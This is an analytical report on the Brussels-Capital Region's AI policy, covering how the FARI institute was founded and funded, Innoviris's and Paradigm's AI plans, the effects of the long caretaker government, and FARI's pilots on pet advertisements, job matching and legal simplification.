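# The Brussels-Capital Region's AI policy and the FARI institute

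## How the Region and two universities set up FARI

The Brussels-Capital Region (the Region) is one of Belgium's three regions, alongside Flanders and Wallonia. It covers the City of Brussels and eighteen surrounding municipalities, and has its own parliament and government. It also has its own policy on artificial intelligence (AI), which outsiders easily confuse with that of the European Union, whose main institutions are in the same city. The Region funds research, supports local companies and tries out AI in its own administration, while the EU makes AI law for 27 countries. The best-known result of the Region's policy is FARI, the AI for the Common Good Institute, a non-profit initiative on AI, data and robotics. Two universities, the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) and the French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB), launched it in 2021 with regional backing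 and European recovery money.

### The Region's powers and its two agencies

Belgium divides government powers by subject. The federal state is responsible for justice, defence, social security and most taxation. The regions handle economic policy, employment services, transport, the environment and the oversight of municipalities, and they can fund research connected with those fields. The language communities are responsible for universities, so VUB gets its basic funding from the Flemish Community and ULB from the French Community. The Region can offer both universities research grants, which is how it came to back FARI.

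The Region has little say over what an AI system may lawfully do. Data protection law and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, apply in Brussels as in the rest of the Union. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a 2024 survey and interviews, reports that Belgium's national AI plan sets some overarching ambitions, while Brussels, Flanders and Wallonia each implement their own policies.

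Two members of the regional government backed FARI. Barbara Trachte was secretary of state for scientific research and economic transition, and Bernard Clerfayt was minister for employment, digital transition, local authorities and animal welfare. FARI's first pilot projects included one on matching job seekers with vacancies and one on illegal animal sales (Quinto, 2022, *FARI officially launches AI for the Common Good projects under NexGenerationEU programme*). Clerfayt's unusual mix of responsibilities helps to explain this combination.

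Each of the two politicians had an agency to work through. Trachte's was Innoviris, which funds research and innovation. Innoviris (2025) describes co-financing as its main tool and sees its role as filling gaps where private investment, federal aid and European programmes are insufficient or poorly suited to Brussels. Under the rates in its *Stratégie Intelligence Artificielle 2024-2029*, a large company developing a product can recover 25% of its costs and a small one 45%. Companies get more if they work with a research centre, and Innoviris then covers the academic partner's costs in full. It also funds doctorates through a regional programme, in which ULB takes part, for PhD students who work with a company or public authority in Brussels.

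Clerfayt's agency was Paradigm, which runs IT for the Region's public bodies. Older documents on FARI use its former initials, CIRB in French and BRIC in English. Paradigm was interested in an AI institute more for public services than for science. In 2022 it was to draw up a roadmap for AI in the Region with FARI, according to ActuIA's *Bruxelles : Améliorer les services publics grâce à l’IA et FARI*.

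### From the launch to the grant agreement

FARI built on earlier AI work at VUB. In 1983 Luc Steels, a VUB professor, created what Innoviris describes as the first AI laboratory in continental Europe. VUB had also planned an AI research centre with companies and imec, a microelectronics research institute. The plan, set out in VUB's *Collaborative Research Institute*, already included a "European Initiative on AI for the Common Good".

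The two rectors, Caroline Pauwels of VUB and Annemie Schaus of ULB, publicly launched the institute in March 2021 during the Belgian AI Week, an event of the national network AI4Belgium. Trachte and Clerfayt endorsed it, and ActuIA, a French news site on AI, reported the launch on 18 March. Researchportal.be's *RRF Project FARI* lists a slightly earlier start date for the VUB project, 1 March 2021. The founders planned three hubs: a research and innovation hub; a think tank on AI, data and society; and a hub where people could test and experience AI (VUB, 2021). The third became the Test and Experience Center.

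FARI had yet to receive most of its money. The regional government had proposed it as one of its flagship projects for the Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF), the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. On 25 June 2021 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, visited FARI with the Belgian prime minister, Alexander De Croo, as part of the approval of Belgium's recovery plan. The institute would receive €10 million over four years, according to VUB's *FARI receives €10 million relaunch funds to boost artificial intelligence in Brussels*. The purposes included an "AI Academy", services for public authorities and a contribution to the Region's own AI strategy.

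Pauwels and Schaus then signed a grant agreement with Trachte, after the regional government had approved €5.1 million from Innoviris for the two universities. VUB's announcement, *With FARI, the Brussels government is investing in artificial intelligence*, is undated, but it mentions a Regional Innovation Plan that the government had approved "in July". FARI presented its recovery-funded projects to the public on 18 January 2022, so the signing most likely took place in the second half of 2021. At about the same time, the other agency, the CIRB, gave each university a grant for FARI. Its *Liste des subventions octroyées* dates both grants to 17 December 2021.

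The signatories emphasized different aims for the institute. Trachte hoped that FARI would make the Region "a pioneer in the use of artificial intelligence" and help its innovation sector stand out. Schaus welcomed a project for "reliable, non-profit, transparent and open" AI. Pauwels stressed the human side of the technology and cooperation with citizens, companies and the public sector. The founders expressed both economic and civic aims at the signing and never formally ranked them.

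### Who belongs to FARI

FARI brings together ten existing research groups, five from each university. VUB's five cover AI, robotics, electronics and informatics, the law of technology, and digital media. ULB's are two AI laboratories, a control engineering group, a centre for the philosophy of law and the Solvay business school. The heads of the groups wrote and approved the institute's manifesto. A scientific board led by Ann Nowé for VUB and Hugues Bersini for ULB oversees the research, according to FARI's *Our Story*. A central team coordinates the institute from BeCentral, a digital campus in Brussels' Central Station. FARI was still using BeCentral in November 2026, when it held the second day of its conference there, according to the programme in FARI's *24 November* (2026). An undated FARI team page lists Karen Boers as director and Carl Mörch (ULB) and Hans de Canck (VUB) as co-directors.

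The 300 researchers nearly always mentioned in connection with FARI are the people in its member groups, most of whom would have been working there without it. At the launch, VUB wrote that FARI "aims at gathering over 300 researchers". By June 2021, VUB described FARI as having more than 300, in ten laboratories and fifteen disciplines. *FARI Institute* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, credits it with coordinating 300. But Innoviris uses the same numbers, ten laboratories and over 300 researchers, for all AI research at VUB and ULB.

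The EU releases RRF money when a country reaches agreed milestones, and one of Belgium's was to have a multidisciplinary team of experts at FARI by the end of 2023. Belgium claimed this milestone in March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Positive preliminary assessment of the satisfactory fulfilment of milestones and targets* (2025), its evidence was a list of 37 experts, with an employment contract and pay slips for each. All the contracts were with VUB or ULB, so on this evidence FARI had no employees of its own. Some of the assignments were small. One VUB staff member, for example, gave FARI 10% of their time for ten months of 2024. Thirteen professors helped steer the work and received no pay for it. The universities signed the letters certifying all this in May 2025, after the assignments had ended. The Commission accepted that Belgium had met the milestone.

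FARI is a network of about 300 people around a paid team roughly an eighth that size. What the institute delivered is better judged against the size of the paid team than that of the whole network.

FARI calls itself independent, which is fair in the sense that two universities lead it and it does not sell anything to make a profit for shareholders. However, the European Commission's project page describes it as led by the universities and "coordinated by Paradigm and Innoviris", the two regional agencies that also handled its money.

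### The money

The published sums for FARI look inconsistent, mainly because several of them describe the same money at different stages. At the launch, ActuIA's *Bruxelles se dote d’un nouvel institut d’intelligence artificielle baptisé FARI* (2021) attributed the €10 million to the Region, as part of the recovery plan. Innoviris' *FARI* describes a €10 million subsidy "supported by" Innoviris, Paradigm and the EU's Recovery and Resilience Facility (RRF). The money came from the RRF, and the two agencies passed it on. In its AI strategy, Innoviris explains that two thirds of the recovery money came through Innoviris and one third through Paradigm, for the years 2021 to 2024. The European Commission puts the EU contribution at €9.91 million, which the other sources round up.

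Two thirds of €9.91 million is about €6.6 million, and one third about €3.3 million. The individual grants fit this only roughly:

- Innoviris granted the universities €5.1 million, some €1.5 million less than its two thirds.
- Clerfayt promised €3.6 million over four years at the January 2022 event, as Quinto reported, including €1 million for pilot projects. This is presumably Paradigm's third, a little over the expected size.
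- Paradigm's two grants of December 2021 came to €705,430 for each university, or €1.41 million together.

Clerfayt's promise and the Innoviris grant total €8.7 million, which leaves about €1.2 million without a clear route. A later Innoviris grant could account for it, but that is a guess. The grants to the universities add up to about €6.5 million, and the only other recipient that the European Commission names is the CIRB, the Region's own IT agency. FARI's "€10 million" was therefore not only a research budget, and up to €3.4 million of it may have stayed with the CIRB for the pilots and for work such as a "digital twin", a computer model of the city.

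The RRF investment was due to end in the last quarter of 2024. From 2025, FARI was to get its funding from the European Regional Development Fund (ERDF, or FEDER in French), which co-finances projects with regional governments. Innoviris announced the change without giving an amount, but the most likely figure is €8 million. According to The Brussels Times' *EU funding for new digital tools in Brussels*, the 24 projects that the Brussels government approved for the 2021–2027 ERDF programme included "BrusselAir", an AI and robotics project of "Brussels Free University", with €8 million from the ERDF and the Region together. The newspaper did not mention FARI, and the university's English name could mean either VUB or ULB. The link to FARI is an inference based on the matching field and fund.

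No end date for the grant has been found either. EU rules allow spending under the 2021–2027 programmes until the end of 2029, so the money must be spent by then. If the €8 million is FARI's and has to last five years, it comes to €1.6 million a year, compared with roughly €2.5 million a year under the RRF. The ERDF money does seem to have arrived in some form. In October 2026, FARI's website showed the fund's banner under "supported by", above a news item by Hannaert (2026), *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*.

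### What "AI for the common good" means

Focus on Belgium's *Artificial intelligence for the common good* explains the "common good" in FARI's name in its everyday sense, as the shared heritage, material or not, that a community needs for life, happiness and fulfilment. It says the institute is expected to offer solutions in health, mobility, energy, education and employment. FARI's *Manifesto* (2022) has no one-sentence definition, but the founders appear to mean AI research and use that serves the general interest of residents and public bodies, respects freedom, equality and solidarity, and involves the people it will affect from the start.

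The values are those of the two universities. The founders do not assume that AI will make people freer, since it can intrude on private life or limit people's room to form their own identity. They also do not expect its risks and benefits to fall equally on everyone, and they argue that equality will take deliberate work on how systems are designed, who does the research and whom the researchers consult. Under solidarity, they raise a problem of collective action, in which an application can satisfy each user but damage something they share. A navigation app, for example, finds each driver the fastest route, but if thousands of drivers follow such advice, they may fill a residential street and leave everybody worse off.

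The founders draw some working rules from this. They promise to be open about FARI's funding, research design and effects on society, and to make code open source "where possible". Lawyers are to help build rights such as privacy and the presumption of innocence into a system's architecture ("legal protection by design"). The think tank is to have citizens assess AI systems and help design them.

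For an actual test of projects, FARI borrows from the EU. In 2019 a group of experts that the European Commission had appointed published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" with seven requirements:

- human control over the system
- safety and technical reliability
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency about how the system works
- fair treatment of a diverse public, without discrimination
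- benefit to society and the environment
- someone who answers for the results

FARI pledges that all its projects "consider" the seven, in research and in use, and that ethical and civic steering committees take part. The wording is weak, since a team can consider transparency and then decide against publishing its code, and FARI attaches no threshold or score to the pledge. Its code of conduct covers how staff, students and contractors behave towards one another and has no rules for AI systems.

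Trustworthy AI and AI for the common good overlap but differ. The seven requirements for trustworthy AI mostly concern how a system works and who answers for it. A bank's fraud filter could be safe, fair and well documented, and meet nearly all of them, without anyone considering it a project for the common good. FARI's term also covers the system's purpose, including whose problem it solves and whether those people had a part in choosing it. Among the seven requirements, only the one on environmental and societal well-being comes close to covering this.

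FARI's "AI for the common good" differs less from AI for economic growth than the name suggests. In the manifesto, the founders reject the "American and Asian model" and the picture of AI as an arms race. They suggest that the caution of Europe's small firms towards digital technology may be a strength. But they also call AI and robotics "an immense new market", want to encourage entrepreneurs, and expect the seven requirements to give Europe a competitive advantage. They welcome growth as long as it respects the values. Innoviris starts from growth, with a target of ten fast-growing AI companies by 2029, but some of what it funds would suit FARI well. It lists a water management project among six joint projects between companies and research centres that shared €5.3 million. A water-saving tool could count as growth policy or as AI for the common good, depending on who asked for it and who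 gets the savings.

The founders admit that "tensions and contradictions" exist between their values, but do not say which value should give way, or who decides. They do accept a duty as researchers to study how to handle these conflicts and explain them to the public. One of their own suggestions for public-sector work, assigning pupils to schools, involves such a conflict. An algorithm could promote equality by mixing pupils from rich and poor districts, or freedom by following parents' choices, and either could meet the seven requirements. An elected government has a special standing to choose between them that a scientific board lacks. But if the government chooses, the common good becomes whatever the government of the day asks for, and an institute that calls itself independent can add little except expertise.

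FARI has treated the question of whether AI serves the public good as open. The theme of its 2024 conference was "Is AI a Public Good?", and the invitation from VUB (2024) asked whether AI for the public good exists at all. The body that comes closest to judging this is an internal ethics group at the funder Innoviris. Under Innoviris's AI plan, the group is to work with FARI, which Innoviris helped to fund, to reserve grants for "ethical, inclusive and responsible" AI.

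## What the Region's AI strategy consists of

The Brussels-Capital Region has an AI plan written by one of its agencies, Innoviris, and a roadmap that its IT agency worked on with FARI. No plan devoted to AI and adopted by the regional government itself has been found. In Brussels, all three kinds of document are called a "strategy", but they differ in how binding they are. A government plan commits its ministers, an agency plan covers the agency's own work within its existing budget and powers, and a roadmap proposed by researchers binds nobody until a government or an agency takes it up.

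The OECD nevertheless writes that Belgium's three regional governments "have their own AI strategies", though its evidence is much stronger for Flanders and Wallonia. Flanders has a policy plan with a yearly budget, a steering group and regular outside evaluations, and Wallonia publishes performance indicators for its programme. For Brussels, the OECD cites Innoviris's plan, Paradigm's work on public services, and the Regional Innovation Plan, in which AI is one priority area.

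In *Chatbot*, an October 2025 booklet for public bodies, Paradigm titled the chapter on its own AI work "une stratégie en construction" (a strategy under construction). This is compatible with the OECD's account, which relied mainly on a plan for funding companies and research. Paradigm was writing about AI inside the administration, where the OECD's claim was premature.

The nearest thing to a government plan for AI is Go4Brussels 2030, the previous government's multi-year plan, though AI is a small part of it. According to the Brussels-Capital Region's summary, *Achieving the digital transition*, the government thought AI and big data could serve its climate, economic and social aims, for example by predicting pollution peaks or saving energy in buildings. It also promised training in AI and a new Digital Economy Plan to follow the earlier one, NextTech.brussels. The summary contains no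 target or budget for AI.

NextTech was an €8 million plan through which hub.brussels, the Region's business agency, encouraged companies to adopt AI. *Brussels Region AI Policy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database, mentions the plan but is mostly about Innoviris's grants. It is the only AI policy in the database that lists the Brussels government as the responsible organisation. The entry gives 2018 as the starting year and the status as "Inactive – initiative complete".

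### The roadmap that FARI proposed

In 2022, Paradigm planned a roadmap with FARI for AI inside the administration. Paradigm also wanted a guidance note and an overview of the resources it would need. FARI took this on as a pilot project, which it describes in its *AI Strategy for the Brussels Region* (2022).

The researchers first compared AI strategies from the other Belgian regions, the rest of the EU and beyond, looking at each strategy's vision, main topics and examples of AI in use. They then read the Brussels government agreements and the strategic plans of the administrations responsible for the Region's core powers. They checked the findings through field work and workshops with the people concerned.

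FARI promised a vision "in line with the current political agenda". That alignment made the roadmap more likely to be adopted, but tied it to a government whose term ended in 2024.

To turn the findings into a plan, the team chose a management method called Objectives-Goals-Strategies-Measures. Suppose the Region wants residents to get building permits faster. That is the objective, stated in words. The goal adds a number and a date to the objective, such as cutting the average wait from eight months to five within three years. The strategy is the chosen way to reach the goal, such as using software that spots missing documents as soon as someone applies. A measure tracks whether the strategy is working, such as the monthly share of applications that are complete at the first attempt. If that share rises but the wait stays the same, missing documents were not the main cause of delay, and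 the Region should try something else.

FARI expected to produce an overall strategy for the administration, with guidelines on data, technology, operations, governance and ethics. In autumn 2026, its project page still described these results in the future tense and had no final text. Paradigm's 2025 chapter on strategy does not mention a roadmap from FARI, although it recommends FARI's training courses a page later. FARI may have delivered a report that neither side published, but the Region probably did not adopt one, since Paradigm still called its strategy "under construction" three years later.

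### Innoviris's plan for 2024-2029

Innoviris wrote its plan around September 2024. It has five objectives:

- to strengthen Brussels as a centre for AI
- to support advanced research in promising niches
- to help local companies, especially small ones, use AI in what they sell
- to widen access to high-performance computing
- to help companies find European partners and funding

The only numerical target is ten fast-growing AI companies, or "scale-ups", by 2029. Innoviris does not define the term or say how many Brussels had in 2024, so it will be hard to tell in 2029 whether ten is an achievement. There is also no total budget. The closing list of actions for 2025 to 2029 has four items, such as encouraging Brussels to take part in EU initiatives, and none has a deadline. Under the method FARI used, Innoviris has set objectives, strategies and one goal, but no measures.

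Innoviris wants companies to go first to sustAIn.brussels, the Region's European Digital Innovation Hub, where advice is mostly free. They can then use a voucher to pay an AI expert to test an idea. The existing innovation vouchers cover 70% of the cost of a job worth up to €10,000. Innoviris was preparing an AI version called "Start IA", which would add about fifteen private providers to the fifteen or so laboratories and research centres already in the scheme. A company with a promising idea could then apply for a larger grant.

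sustAIn.brussels has five partners: VUB, ULB, BeCentral, the technology industry federation Agoria, and Sirris, an industrial research centre that coordinates the hub. Innoviris puts its funding at €1.4 million a year from the Region and the EU together. The OECD gives €2.1 million for 2022 to 2024, which is exactly half of three years at that rate, so it may have counted only one funder's share. Innoviris intended to support a second phase from autumn 2025, and making the hub permanent is the first action on its list.

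The plan names the AI Act as a basis for the ethics check that Innoviris's internal group is to carry out with FARI. The Act is a weak filter for this purpose because most ordinary business software easily meets its requirements. The plan contains no stricter criteria and does not give FARI a veto.

FARI would also have a conflict of interest, because its member groups apply for the same money. VUB's electronics and informatics department, which belongs to FARI, is a partner in two of the six largest AI projects that Innoviris selected in the 2025 round. When Innoviris announced that round, it mentioned "responsible, useful and inclusive AI" but not an ethics review or FARI.

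### What Innoviris has paid for

Innoviris began funding AI before it had a plan. Its first call for AI projects, in 2016, brought companies and academic researchers together in 19 projects. The plan gives the total funding as €12 million, while Innoviris' *Artificial Intelligence in Brussels* gives €10.9 million. The agency does not explain the difference, which may be between what it promised and what it finally paid.

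In 2020 the Region spent €2 million on computing time on LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, which Brussels companies and laboratories can apply to use. According to the OECD, the federal government and Wallonia each contributed €5 million and Flanders €3.5 million. Brussels therefore paid about 13% of the Belgian total, slightly more than its share of the population. Large language models have since made computing power far more important, and in the 2024 plan Innoviris said it still had to work out a suitable strategy for companies.

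The latest round of AI grants awarded €7.3 million to 46 projects through two programmes that Innoviris had outlined in its plan. The grants can therefore be compared with the plan.

| | Plan (2024) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI: launch | End of 2024 | Two calls in 2025 |
| Generative AI: largest grant | €70,000 (70% of €100,000) | €56,000 |
| Physical AI: budget | €6 million | €5.3 million |
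| Physical AI: projects | 7 or 8 | 6 |

Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Innoviris received 91 applications for this programme and approved 40, for a total of €2 million, an average of €50,000 each. The money pays for feasibility studies and first prototypes, so a grant is weak evidence that a product will follow. Innoviris presents the programme as being for small and medium-sized companies, but the recipients also include the National Lottery and the Belgian digital services arm of the telecoms group Orange. The projects range from synthetic tissue images for cancer research at the Jules Bordet Institute to personalised recommendations for "eco-conscious hair care".

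"Physical AI" is Innoviris's term for systems that take in data from sensors and act on the real world. In the plan, Innoviris explained that Brussels had excellent robotics researchers but little robotics industry, and that it wanted to bring the two together. Each project therefore had to pair companies with a research partner. Thirteen groups expressed interest and six won funding, at almost €900,000 per project.

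Judging by their titles, most of the six projects are about inspection and monitoring. They include fault detection in infrastructure, quality control for prefabricated buildings, measurement of curved glass and diagnosis of historic façades. VUB's robotics group takes part in one. Builders and water managers could use the results, but the projects are only loosely related to the robotics industry that Innoviris had in mind.

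The €7.3 million excludes AI projects funded outside the two AI programmes. Innoviris' *Rapport d'activités 2025* also lists a €500,000 award to Leexi, a company that uses AI to transcribe and summarise meetings, and a health research project that aims to predict cardiovascular disease risk with AI. The two programmes alone made up about a sixth of the €43.7 million that Innoviris invested that year. The agency now puts its total investment in AI since 2016 at more than €100 million. The figure on its older web page was €35 million, but the new one also covers infrastructure and support services, so part of the increase probably comes from broader counting.

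Flanders spent €153.5 million on AI in 2024, the latest year for which the OECD has a figure. Of this, €35 million was for its AI plan and the rest went through ordinary research and innovation funding. Flanders has more than five times as many residents as Brussels, so spending per resident on Innoviris's two AI programmes is roughly level with the Flemish plan, and the difference is in the ordinary funding. If Innoviris's €100 million works out at about €10 million a year, Brussels spends a little over a third as much per resident as Flanders does in total. This rough comparison leaves out the Flemish research money that VUB can apply for.

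### Paradigm's preparations for AI in the administration

Paradigm's booklet is the best account of where the regional administration stood in late 2025. The agency had set up an AI Advisory Board to bring together the skills it needed to develop a strategy. The board's first task is to check that projects fit Paradigm's role and to rank them by return on investment, efficiency and quality. It also approves their technical design with Paradigm's architecture board, oversees data quality, assesses ethical and legal risks, and helps staff adopt new tools. The board falls short of FARI's idea of the common good because residents have no stated role in choosing projects.

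Paradigm had written an AI security policy and a guide to good practice for its own staff, and it offered them courses on generative AI, writing prompts and critical thinking. It was preparing a wider trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and a network of "AI ambassadors" to spread good habits and report back on what worked. Other regional bodies and the nineteen municipalities could copy the policy and guide, but Paradigm did not present them as binding on anyone else.

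The most ambitious idea was a regional "AI Agents Delivery Platform". An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps without instructions for each one. To organise a meeting, for example, it would check when people are free, book a room, send the invitations and draft an agenda. After trials with chatbots in 2024, Paradigm concluded that most public bodies in the Region had similar repetitive work to automate. It proposed to find out what they needed, build the agents itself and install them in each body's existing systems.

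Sharing a platform makes sense in a region with so many small administrations, which would otherwise each have to buy and check their own tools. But one security flaw or bad design choice could then affect many services at once. In October 2025 Paradigm was still studying the idea and gave no budget or launch date.

### Twenty months of caretaker government

After the regional election of June 2024, the parties took 613 days to form a coalition, as Belga's *Brussels parties reach coalition agreement 613 days after elections* reported. Until then, Rudi Vervoort's outgoing government stayed on as a caretaker, handling current business without taking major new decisions. It also had to work with provisional monthly budgets, according to The Brussels Times' *New Brussels Government wants to speed up pace for 2026 budget* (2026). The Region's finances were also poor. Brussels Signal's *Brussels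 agrees on government after 613 days of deadlock* (2026) reported that even with €1 billion in emergency credit, the Region still had a negative outlook from the rating agency Standard & Poor's.

The clearest account of the effects comes from hub.brussels (2026). In its report on 2025, the business agency complained of slower decisions, delays to expected schemes, suspended work and tighter budgets across its work in general. For AI, the main loss was probably political, because Innoviris finished its plan about three months after the election, when no government was in a position to make it a commitment of the whole Region or add new money. Innoviris also wanted to shorten the wait between a grant application and the official decision, for which it needed the budget minister and its own minister's office. Its generative AI call started later than planned, but Innoviris has not blamed the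 caretaker period for this.

Much of the work continued without a full government because agencies could carry on programmes that already had a legal basis. They could fund and test AI, but nobody had the authority to decide its overall purpose for the Region. Innoviris followed its Regional Innovation Plan for 2021 to 2027, and in 2025 it supported 406 projects under what it called the constraints of the caretaker regime. All 46 of the new AI grants date from this period. Paradigm also ran its chatbot trials mostly without a full government, and published its ideas for an agent platform four months before one took office.

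### The new government since February 2026

The new government took office on 14 February 2026, with Boris Dilliès as minister-president. Dirk De Smedt, who already held finance and the budget, also took on digital transition and the civil service. Laurent Hublet received the economy, the digital economy and employment. The ministers have little room for new spending. Under the 2026 budget, the government aims to cut the deficit to €957 million this year and balance the books by 2029, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels Parliament approves 2026 budget* (2026).

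The coalition agreement is ambitious about AI as an industry. Fadila Laanan, a socialist member of the regional parliament, summarised it in a question to Hublet on 15 April 2026, recorded in the Brussels Parliament's *Compte rendu intégral des interpellations et des questions* (2026). She said the coalition wants to make Brussels a capital of AI, attract foreign investors through targeted trade missions, and strengthen the role of Innoviris and hub.brussels in technology projects. Laanan objected that a strategy could not stop at attractiveness and "marketing économique". She asked what the Region would do about jobs and training, how it would keep the projects it funds ethical, and which indicators it would use to judge the results.

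Hublet replied that the Region wanted to use AI to improve public services without a large increase in cost to the taxpayer, and that his administration had begun to study what others were doing. He said the Region also wanted to build up an AI industry around Brussels' position as the capital of Europe. He cited an estimate by view.brussels, the Region's labour market observatory, that 75% of jobs in Brussels would eventually be exposed to AI, and said he would not be surprised if the true figure were higher. In such studies, exposure usually means that AI could change some of the tasks in a job, not that the job will disappear. The observatory published a closer study of the health sector in 2025 and was working on one about business consultancy.

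On ethics, Hublet referred Laanan to Innoviris's plan for 2024-2029 and to FARI, which he described as a link between universities, companies and public authorities. He named no indicators and announced no new AI plan, money or targets. His answer amounts to the first endorsement of Innoviris's plan by a minister with full powers.

Two months later Hublet presented "Brussels All.In", his roadmap for the economy up to 2029. Its priority sectors are healthcare, innovation, urban production, and culture and leisure. The summary in the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels All.In* mentions digitalisation and new technologies but not AI, even though the Region wants to become a capital of AI. Some AI projects could still get support under healthcare or innovation.

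De Smedt has talked about AI mainly as a tool for the administration. On 13 April 2026 he told the Brussels Parliament that he was reviewing the Region's web strategy, under which public bodies move their content to a single site, be.brussels. He wanted to use AI to simplify the strategy further, since people are changing how they look for information online. In the same session he said the Region was considering how to develop its geographic data systems, including digital twins and AI, but it had no timetable for a digital twin of the whole Region and no region-wide budget for running one.

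His larger project is to reform the administration. The first pillar brings together support services such as human resources, according to The Brussels Times' *Brussels Government approves first major administrative reform*. The second covers core functions now spread across independent bodies, and the coalition agreement gives both pillars priority in 2026, as The Brussels Times' *No more 'institutional lasagna' as Brussels starts updating its administration* (2026) reported.

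De Smedt explained his reasons to parliament using the example of digital accessibility. To answer a single question about it, he had needed information from Paradigm, the equality service and several other departments. He argued that responsibility was so scattered that nobody could be held to account if something went wrong. AI policy has the same weakness, because Innoviris is responsible for research grants, hub.brussels for promoting business and Paradigm for the administration's own systems. De Smedt wants to centralise responsibility for accessibility in the first pillar, but he did not say in that debate who should be responsible for AI.

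## AI projects in Brussels public services

In Brussels, the term "AI project" covers work at different stages, from research to pilots to services in use. A research project produces knowledge, such as a new method, and can succeed even if no administration uses it. A pilot tests a tool on a real administrative problem, on a small scale and for a limited time. A service in use is one that officials or residents can rely on in their everyday business, and someone is responsible for keeping it running.

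Official accounts tend not to distinguish clearly between pilots and services. The European Commission, for example, counts four FARI pilots as "completed" in 2022. FARI may well have finished the work by then, but administrations did not necessarily adopt it. One of the four was the AI roadmap, which the Region probably never adopted. The other three dealt with pet advertisements, job matching and the complexity of regional law.

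### Finding illegal pet advertisements

The Brussels animal welfare service asked for help because it had too few staff to watch the many websites where people sell animals. Clerfayt, its minister, made the project one of FARI's pilots. Hugues Bersini's IRIDIA laboratory at ULB led it, and Ann Nowé's AI Lab at VUB oversaw the models.

The software searches for animal advertisements on sites such as Facebook and 2dehands, a Belgian marketplace for second-hand goods. It uses the text and pictures to check within seconds whether an advertisement complies with animal welfare law. Many sellers did not mention the required vaccination documents. According to ActuIA, some used a fake licence number or somebody else's, and many disguised their advertisements as offers of household products.

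VUB reported that the researchers had screened 33,500 advertisements since January 2022 and were adding about 200 a day. More than 8,000 were for dogs, more than 6,000 for birds and almost 4,000 for cats. Only 4% came from breeders. The researchers put the total value of the advertisements at almost €8 million, or roughly €240 each.

VUB also reported that none of the advertisements fully complied with the law. This makes the software's results hard to judge, because a program that flagged every advertisement would always be right. An understaffed inspectorate needs to distinguish traffickers from families whose dog has had puppies. VUB's co-director at FARI, Hans De Canck, said that the models also identify people who advertise in good faith, so that officials can explain the rules to them. VUB gave no error rates for this or any other part of the screening.

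Only 10% of the advertisements came from Brussels, compared with 50% from Flanders and 40% from Wallonia. Animal welfare is a regional responsibility in Belgium, so the Brussels service could follow up only about 3,350 of the 33,500 advertisements. The rest would be useful to the other two regions, or as evidence to put pressure on the websites, which De Canck mentioned as a side benefit.

According to VUB, FARI's link with investigators, officials and police gave the Brussels services new impetus. VUB reported no inspections or fines, and no later account of inspectors using the software has surfaced, so the project counts as a finished pilot. Its purpose served the common good, since a public body asked for the project and both animals and buyers stood to gain. FARI also wants the people affected to be involved from the start, but VUB did not mention any role for pet owners or animal welfare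 groups.

### Matching job seekers with vacancies

FARI began its employment pilot in October 2021 with Actiris, the Region's public employment service, to improve the algorithm that matches job seekers with vacancies. ActuIA noted that the algorithm sometimes led to unsuitable offers. Actiris's IT team helped define what the agency needed.

FARI's *Employment project* (2022) describes how researchers trained an AI system to put Actiris's job offers and job seekers' profiles into a standard format. The format comes from a catalogue in which each job and skill has its own reference. If a woman writes in French that she has cleaned offices, and an employer advertises in Dutch for a cleaner, the system links both texts to the same entry and can match them without translating either. This is an advantage in Brussels, where the system has to handle French, Dutch and English.

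The catalogue may not include new jobs, and FARI described it as biased against emerging jobs and under-represented sectors. A search that accepts only near-perfect matches can also return no results. FARI's researchers wanted to compare the free text of offers and profiles as well, and to relax the conditions so that job seekers could see vacancies that fit reasonably well. They also hoped to build a recommendation system that would learn from users' clicks, as Netflix does, and suggest work outside a person's previous field. However, if people mostly click on jobs they already know, the system could steer them back towards those jobs.

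FARI wanted the project mainly to help people looking for work that does not require a degree, which fits its idea of equality. According to FARI, most research that employment agencies draw on concerns highly skilled candidates and puts employers' needs first.

The measure of success did not match this priority. FARI said it would judge the project by how well the solution fitted into Actiris's systems, but a tool could fit in well without helping anyone find a job. A better test would compare how many low-skilled job seekers found work, and how long they kept it, with and without the new matching.

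In September 2022, the two teams were still working to integrate the tool into Actiris's software. FARI published no matching results with its description and did not report that Actiris had put the tool into service. On this evidence, the tool was a pilot that came close to adoption, but it is unknown whether Actiris adopted it.

### Making regional law easier to find and simpler

The third pilot, SimpLex, was part of Easy Way, the Region's 2020–2025 plan to simplify administration, which the agency easy.brussels runs. Gregory Lewkowicz, a law professor at ULB, led SimpLex.

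SimpLex first had to find the region's legislation because Brussels, unlike Flanders, Wallonia and the French Community, had no database of its own laws. According to Dalla Giovanna's *SimpLex or Administrative Simplification in the Digital Age*, the documentalists who prepare files for members of parliament searched eight departments in a federal database, then the official gazette, then another database with 44 filters, and finally the websites of municipalities and other bodies. Some texts, such as ministerial circulars, had never appeared in any of these sources.

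The team reached an agreement with the Ministry of Justice to extract new Brussels texts automatically from the official gazette, and copied the older ones from the federal database. It then converted them to Akoma Ntoso, an international format for legal documents that marks titles, articles and lists so that computers can recognise them. The format keeps successive versions of a law together, which makes it easier to see what an amendment changed. The team planned separate access for citizens, lawmakers and software developers, with the data open for developers to reuse.

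Once the texts were in order, the researchers measured how complicated they were with the Flesch test, which rates readability from the length of sentences and words, and a similarity measure that finds expressions with nearly the same meaning. They also retrained a language model to check texts against two legal principles. Under the "once only" principle, an administration may not ask people for information that public bodies already hold. If a draft regulation required applicants to attach proof of address, for example, the model should flag it, because the National Register already has the address. Under the principle of technological neutrality, the law should not favour registered post over email, for instance, without good reason.

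There was a practical need for such a test. easy.brussels' *Bilan 2019-2023* describes an analysis of 31 administrative forms that together accounted for more than 640,000 user contacts a year. Many administrations were still asking for information they already had or could get from official databases, even though the Brussels Parliament had passed a "once only" law in 2020.

A law written in short sentences can still involve five authorities and a dozen exceptions. The team therefore also wanted to score the rule itself, by translating it into computer code and counting the actors and logical steps. This approach, known as "rules as code", works best for rules with definite conditions, such as an income limit. As Dalla Giovanna points out, words like "reasonable" and "good faith" have no equivalent in code, and applying a coded version blindly could have unintended effects. A coded version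 can still help measure complexity, as long as officials do not use it to decide cases.

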